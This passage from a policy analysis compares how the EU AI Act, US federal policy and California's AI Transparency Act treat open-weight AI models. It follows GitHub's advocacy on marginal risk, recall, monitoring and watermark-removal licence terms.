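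The table compares Article 28b with the coalition's tiers and with the final duties on an open model that does not pose "systemic risk".

| Parliament's requirement | Coalition's proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Baseline | Not required |
| Data governance | Baseline | Copyright policy only |
| Technical documentation | Baseline | Waived |
| Summary of copyrighted training data | Baseline | Required, for all training content |
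| Quality management | Upper tier | Not required |
| Energy logging | Upper tier | Waived with the documentation |
| Ten-year records | Upper tier | Not required |
| Registration in EU database | Upper tier | Not required |

The Act is more lenient on several points than the coalition had asked. This does not clearly benefit the bank, which needs to know how OLMo 3 was tested and where it fails. The law leaves Ai2 to decide whether to disclose most of that, although the coalition had called detailed documentation necessary for any successful open-source project.

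The coalition did worse on repositories. Parliament's draft had said that posting a component in a repository was not placing it on the market. In the final text, *Recital 103* says only that posting is not in itself "monetisation". This wording affects whether a developer keeps the open-source exceptions, not whether the Act applies at all. A developer who charges for the model or for related support can lose those exceptions. The final text also exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from having to help downstream firms, but *Recital 89* excludes general-purpose models from this exemption.

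The negotiators also did not accept the request on testing, as the research exemption still excludes tests in real-world conditions. They did create an AI Office and describe what "AI components" are. There is no evidence in the record that the coalition caused any of these results. Osborne does credit open-source advocates with a small later change to the draft code of practice, which helps providers comply. The code's documentation form stopped requiring developers to have an acceptable-use policy.

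None of the exceptions apply to a model that poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations such as additions or multiplications). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

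Some of these duties suit open-weight models poorly. Protecting weights from theft achieves little after the developer has published them, and the developer cannot see most incidents on other people's computers. Testing before release matters more for an open model, though, because the developer cannot take it back.

### The 2025 guidelines and enforcement

The European Commission explained how it would apply these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) quotes the example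 of a model uploaded for the first time to a public repository. The law firm Freshfields notes that the developer is the provider even if someone else hosts the repository. For a consortium, the provider may be the coordinator, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

Publishing a large enough model usually makes its developer a provider, but many research projects fall below the threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated as six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. The largest model in EleutherAI's project has 12 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of the threshold. None of the project's 2,464 checkpoints would normally make EleutherAI a provider. The larger version of OLMo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained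 on more than five trillion tokens, which took about 10^24 operations, so Ai2 appears to be a provider with the lighter duties. The bank can fine-tune OLMo 3 without becoming the provider of a new model unless it uses more than a third of the original computation.

A volunteer group that exceeds the threshold but runs no business could still argue that its upload is not supply on the market. The Act defines such supply as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

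According to Orrick, the Commission's guidelines let an open-source licence include reasonable safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to the public, which the first draft did not allow. The ban on medical advice in BLOOM's licence might be allowed under the guidelines, although it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard.

The duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market by the first date have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a small laboratory, the fixed sum is the greater concern. An order to withdraw a model would stop official downloads but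 would not remove copies that people already had.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not markedly change Article 53. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases. This weakens the complaint that the law penalises openness, because a closed developer can owe the same duties as an open one, and more.

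### Atkinson's case against exemptions

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), David Atkinson, a former Ai2 lawyer who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, rejects even the lighter treatment. He argues that generative AI should meet the same legal standards whether or not it is open. He singles out the coalition's description of open foundation models as "first and foremost research artifacts". The licences of the most popular models do not limit them to research, and businesses use them freely.

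He is right about this, and the coalition's description is now outdated. The coalition said that open models were meant to be used only after adaptation, unlike commercial models already tuned for conversation. But OLMo 3 and gpt-oss-120b both come in versions that can hold a conversation without further adaptation.

Article 2 of the Act expressly keeps open-source systems under Article 50, which requires telling people they are dealing with AI and labeling generated content. Atkinson misreads the Act when he says that open models escape these duties. Recital 104 does mention relief from "transparency-related requirements", but this refers to the documentation duties on model providers. His complaint about copyright also has less force in the EU than elsewhere, because the Act does not exempt open providers from its copyright duties.

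His argument about control is harder to answer. A company that runs a closed model can add a filter or cut off an abusive customer. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can do neither, and users can remove its safeguards.

The coalition answered that openness lets outsiders find and explain faults. It cited Lensa, an app that turned photographs into flattering portraits and produced sexualised images of women. The app used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, LAION's public image collection. A reporter could search the collection and identify pictures that contributed to the behaviour. With a closed model, the reporter could have documented the bias but not traced it to particular images.

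Atkinson uses the same collection as evidence for his side. Researchers found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in it years after its release, when developers had already trained widely used image generators on it. Public access made the discovery possible, and the same material in a private collection might never have been noticed. But LAION could not recall the copies or the models. Openness helped people diagnose both problems but did not let anyone correct them everywhere, which is a reason to check data and models before release.

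Atkinson would exempt only non-profit institutions whose main purpose is scientific research. They would have to release their work under licences that allow only non-commercial use and apply the same terms to modified versions, and they could give access only to verified researchers. These conditions would keep models away from most people who might misuse them, but nothing that meets the ordinary definition of open source would qualify. Ai2 could qualify only by withdrawing the permission that lets the bank use OLMo 3.

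## Regulating systems and uses instead of model weights in the United States

Linksvayer gave his own view in a late-2023 interview with Tech Wire Asia. The article, which mostly paraphrases him, reports that he wanted rules to depend on the risk of the field in which a company deploys AI. Under that approach, medical regulators would oversee a diagnostic tool and financial regulators would oversee a mortgage chatbot, regardless of the model each used.

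He also conceded that open models can be harder to regulate, because nobody can easily have them "pulled from the market". This is a drawback, since ordering dangerous products withdrawn from sale is one of a product regulator's main powers. But Linksvayer thought open models' transparency was a significant advantage, and he expected open source to produce much of the progress in responsible AI.

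### The 2024 filing

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to ask for comments on models with widely available weights. The order concerned "dual-use" models, meaning large general models that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. GitHub (2024) replied on 27 March with a 22-page filing. Linksvayer and Peter Cihon signed it for the company, so it is better evidence of Linksvayer's views than the unsigned papers on the EU AI Act.

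The case against restricting weights has four premises:

- What a model can do, and the harm it does, depend on the whole AI system and on how people use it.
- Limits on models block more good use than abuse.
- The evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.
- Wide access to models makes society more resilient to misuse.

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what closed models, books and internet search already make possible. If a downloadable model explains lock-picking no better than a library book does, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if burglars use it. GitHub insisted on this comparison in its filing because comparing a release with a world that has no AI would attribute to open models harms that closed ones also cause.

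The premise about good use and abuse comes from GitHub's blog summary of the filing. The filing gives reasons for it but doesn't estimate how much there is of either. Under a restriction, criminals could still use models released in other countries, while lawful users would lose lower prices, reproducible research, and the ability to train a model further on records that may not leave a hospital or government office. But counting uses is a poor test if a few abuses could do enormous damage. The filing's best answer is that a restriction in one country would not stop those few either. That answer is strong when capable weights are available from abroad, as they are from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but weaker for a model well ahead of everything already published.

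### Reckless and malicious use

GitHub's filing divides harms by the user's intent, into reckless and malicious use. Reckless use means relying on an untrustworthy system, which results in biased decisions, accidents or leaks of private data. Malicious use covers fraud, hacking, harassment and designing weapons.

For reckless use, Linksvayer and Cihon claimed that open weights add no risk compared with closed models and may reduce it, because downstream developers who can read the documentation, code and data will choose better applications. This reasoning fits OLMo 3 but not a release of weights alone. Even for OLMo 3, the claim of no added risk is too strong, because a company that hosts a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once, while the bank with the mortgage chatbot has to learn of a new version and install it.

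They conceded that open weights increase the risk of malicious use, because people can run them without the filters and monitoring that closed services commonly have. They then divided potential abusers into three groups.

National governments can train their own powerful models, so withholding weights from them achieves little. The filing cites models from the United Arab Emirates and China with more than 100 billion weights. Seeing what a closed model can do may be enough to prompt a well-funded government to develop an equivalent.

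Published weights could give armed groups and criminal organisations something they might otherwise lack. GitHub wanted a separate analysis for each type of harm, covering every step an attacker must complete. Someone who gets advice on a weapon from a model still has to obtain materials and build the weapon. GitHub acknowledged in a footnote to the filing that hacking has no such physical barrier.

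Individuals may also lack the means, but GitHub expected their misuse to be frequent, uneven in skill and, in a way, useful. In its filing, GitHub compared this misuse to software security, where a state has trouble keeping a flaw secret for its own attacks if many independent researchers are finding flaws and getting them patched. The comparison works for hacking because each discovery can lead to a repair that protects everyone. GitHub wrote that "similar arguments" extend to other kinds of malicious use, but did not show how. For example, a teenager whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her does not benefit from the tool being widely available, and no patch will undo the harm.

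The filing's better answer to deepfakes is to focus regulation on apps that make misuse easy, such as deepfake generators. It reasons that few people can retrain a model, more can run one, and far more can use a finished app. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a California bill analysis, reports that people visited "nudification" sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. It also says that open-source models made the technology cheaper and easier to get. Enforcement against the sites, which are visible targets, therefore addresses the most common route to the harm but leaves the open-source models available. GitHub's argument also relied on a shortage of skilled people, which has eased since 2024 because AI coding agents can now do much of the work of setting up a model.

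### Monitoring, recall and ability in the weights

Unlike the publisher of open weights, the host of a closed model can cut off abusers. GitHub replied in its filing that a closed service's own safeguards sometimes struggle to detect or prevent malicious use, including its use to generate misinformation or malicious code. This is plausible, because a security tester and a thief may ask for the same program. But a host can also review all of an account's requests over several weeks, and even imperfect monitoring stops some abusers.

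GitHub proposed monitoring how models spread instead of monitoring individual users. Governments and researchers would track which models people share on social media, build into popular apps and use in software projects on sites like GitHub. Police would collect statistics on crimes involving AI, and databases of AI incidents would record the model involved. GitHub suggested that it could contribute data. Such a programme could show whether open weights were becoming a serious problem or closed services were a worse one, but it would not interrupt an attack.

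GitHub also has rules for what it hosts. They allow material with both good and bad uses, such as code that demonstrates a security flaw, but the filing says they would not allow a model that someone had modified for malicious ends. The filing also says that GitHub did not let people run open models on its site. That changed in August 2024, when the company launched GitHub Models, a service for trying out models including Meta's Llama 3.1. This made GitHub one of the companies that can monitor how people use a model.

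The filing acknowledges that "once released, a model cannot be fully recalled." It suggests procedures for announcing a recall, which would help honest users but would not stop others from using the model. The remaining option is to check models before release, which Linksvayer and Cihon partly accepted. They suggested that developers of a new kind of model consider a staged release, such as offering it as a hosted service or to selected people before publishing the weights. They also asked US government bodies to say which abilities and levels of performance "may weigh against open release", and supported research into safeguards that users cannot easily remove from the weights.

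Staged release would be voluntary, but these proposals treat the model itself as something to test and sometimes withhold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that evaluation and regulation should focus on systems. GitHub bases that claim on the fact that additional software, such as a program that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, can greatly increase what the model can do. That supports testing models with such software attached, but it is a poor reason to leave the weights out of the law. The software is freely available, so a model that seems harmless on its own may become dangerous after release, and with the same software a stronger model will still find more security flaws than a weaker one.

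The filing named the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, as a place to develop voluntary guidance on releases. GitHub co-hosted a workshop with the Partnership in 2024, and the resulting paper proposed safety measures for each participant in the supply chain, including the original developers, hosting sites and app makers.

### NTIA's conclusion and the evidence since

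NTIA's report, published in July 2024, took a position close to GitHub's. After assessing marginal risk, NTIA advised against restricting the release of weights at that time because the evidence did not justify it. It also advised the government to keep collecting evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to restrict later models. NTIA had received hundreds of comments, so GitHub's influence is impossible to isolate.

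California came closer to regulating models directly. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected, among other things, that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, which is consistent with Linksvayer's position.

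GitHub's claim was about the evidence in early 2024, and it is now much weaker for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking by only four to five months. In one respect this short gap supports GitHub, because an open model adds little ability to what closed models already have. But an attacker can use a closed model only through its owner's filters and monitoring, so open models should be compared with closed services that have their safeguards on. By that comparison, an equally able model without safeguards adds a good deal to what an attacker can do.

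The gap also means that when a closed model becomes able to find a new class of flaws, software makers have perhaps four or five months to repair their products before people can download a model with a similar ability. That may be enough time for a large cloud company, but it may be too little for a hospital with old equipment.

None of this measures crime, and to estimate the marginal risk, researchers would need to know how many attacks used open weights and whether the attackers could have managed with a closed service. GitHub had asked governments to collect this kind of data. The hacking results also prove little about weapons design, where the physical barriers remain. Still, the 2024 sentence about available evidence is now out of date.

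### The 2026 open letter

More than 200 organisations, including GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter lists no individuals, so Linksvayer is not a signatory, although his employer is.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control a model after releasing its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also accept that attackers already use advanced AI. The case for openness therefore rests less than it did in 2024 on a lack of evidence of harm, and more on the argument that people who protect computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, since thieves can steal closed weights too and outsiders may not notice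 when a closed model goes wrong.

The defensive argument has some force. A small security firm can run an open model on a client's confidential code without sending the code to anyone, and no provider can cut off its access. But the argument supports giving defenders access, which doesn't require giving it to everyone at once. GitHub's own 2024 filing described a staged release, in which selected people receive the weights first. The letter doesn't mention this option. It asks for public spending on computing power and shared datasets and warns against "premature restrictions", but it doesn't explain when a restriction would no longer be premature or what finding would justify holding a model back.

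### California's AI Transparency Act

The fight over California's AI Transparency Act concerned a narrower duty, labelling. The Act requires developers of generative AI to embed a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The mark, called a latent disclosure, identifies the developer, the system and the time of creation. Anyone who can edit an open model's software may be able to remove the step that adds the mark, so the legislature had to decide what the original developer should do about it.

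The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required developers to revoke a user's licence within 96 hours of learning that the user had modified the system so that it could no longer include the required disclosures in its output. At first this applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. In 2026 Senator Josh Becker proposed in SB 1000 to remove that threshold and rewrite the licence rule. GitHub then joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for amendments.

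*Advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act to protect open source* (Tucker, 2026) announced the coalition's letter on GitHub's blog on 23 June. Linksvayer's name is not on the post, but someone with the username "mlinksva", which matches his GitHub email address, submitted it to the discussion site Hacker News.

GitHub objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, for example, a developer grants everyone permanent permission to use and modify the work, and cannot withdraw it if somebody removes a watermark. The June draft conflicted with such licences by requiring developers to make continued compliance with the Act a condition of the licence and to terminate a known violator's permission within 72 hours. GitHub argued that termination was unnecessary because the Act already covered anyone who modified and deployed a system. It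 preferred the approach of an EU code of practice, under which telling downstream users about good documentation practice is enough.

Software Freedom Conservancy's reply came from the policy fellow who had opposed OSI's definition of open-source AI. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, made three main points:

- The widely used generative systems are not open source anyway, and GitHub had not named one that the bill would stop.
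- Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add further terms, so a company could add the ones California wanted.
- The GNU General Public License (GPL) already ends a user's permission if the user breaks its terms, and it forbids distribution by anyone whose other legal duties conflict with it.

The demand for an example was fair. One is FLUX.1 [schnell], an image model whose weights Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0 in 2024. Kühn could answer that a model without its training data is not open source, which is the dispute over OSI's definition again, but the conflict with the licence is the same either way. Adding a term to the MIT licence is legal, but a licence that forbids people to remove a feature would probably no longer count as open source. The GPL argument supports GitHub's warning more than Kühn seems to intend. Under the GPL, a developer who cannot obey both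 the licence and California law has to stop distributing the model, which is the outcome GitHub was warning about.

WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works on video evidence, defended termination for a different reason. In its experience, hidden marks mostly disappear after the content or system leaves the original developer's control. It argued that without termination, a business could remove the marks and carry on "indefinitely and without consequence". WITNESS overlooked the option of binding that business directly by law, which the legislature then did.

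The bill became law on 30 September, the deadline for Newsom's office to act on it. The final text, as CalMatters (2026) reproduces it, lets the developer choose between terminating the licence and sending a notice.

| | 2024 Act | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over one million monthly users | Any size | Any size |
| Duty when licensing | Require users to keep the marking ability | Require compliance and reserve a right to terminate | Tell users their legal duties |
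| Duty on learning of a violation | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send notice within 72 hours |
| Violator's duty | Stop using the system | Stop using or sharing it, including copies | After notice, fix it or stop, and report back within 96 hours |

Suppose an advertising company downloads FLUX.1 [schnell], removes the marking step and offers the modified model to the public. If Black Forest Labs finds out, it can now notify the company without revoking the Apache licence. The company must then restore the marks or stop offering the model. If it does neither, or fails to report back, Black Forest Labs must tell the state's Attorney General, who can seek $5,000 per violation. The company keeps its copyright permission even though state law forbids the unmarked use. This fits the 2024 filing, in which Linksvayer and Cihon argued that public policy, rather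 than copyright licences, should govern responsible use.

The coalition won a workaround for its main objection, but the law includes more enforcement than the coalition had proposed. The law is weak at detecting violations because it applies only when the developer knows of an identifiable violator, and it does not require the developer to look for one. Most people who download open weights are anonymous to the publisher, so many violations will never lead to a notice.

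Removing the user threshold may be the larger problem for small developers. A hobbyist who publishes an image model in California now has to provide marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible, and a free tool for checking them. The hobbyist can point to someone else's compatible tool, but the law doesn't specify how difficult to remove the marks can feasibly be when every user can edit the software.

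GitHub itself faces a legal risk that its June post did not mention. Starting on 1 January 2027, a 2025 California amendment will bar sites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering ones that do not add the required marks. The definition covers any site that offers model weights or source code for download, with no minimum size. Weights alone may not add a mark if a separate program does the marking, so GitHub will have to determine whether a repository containing only weights breaks the rule.
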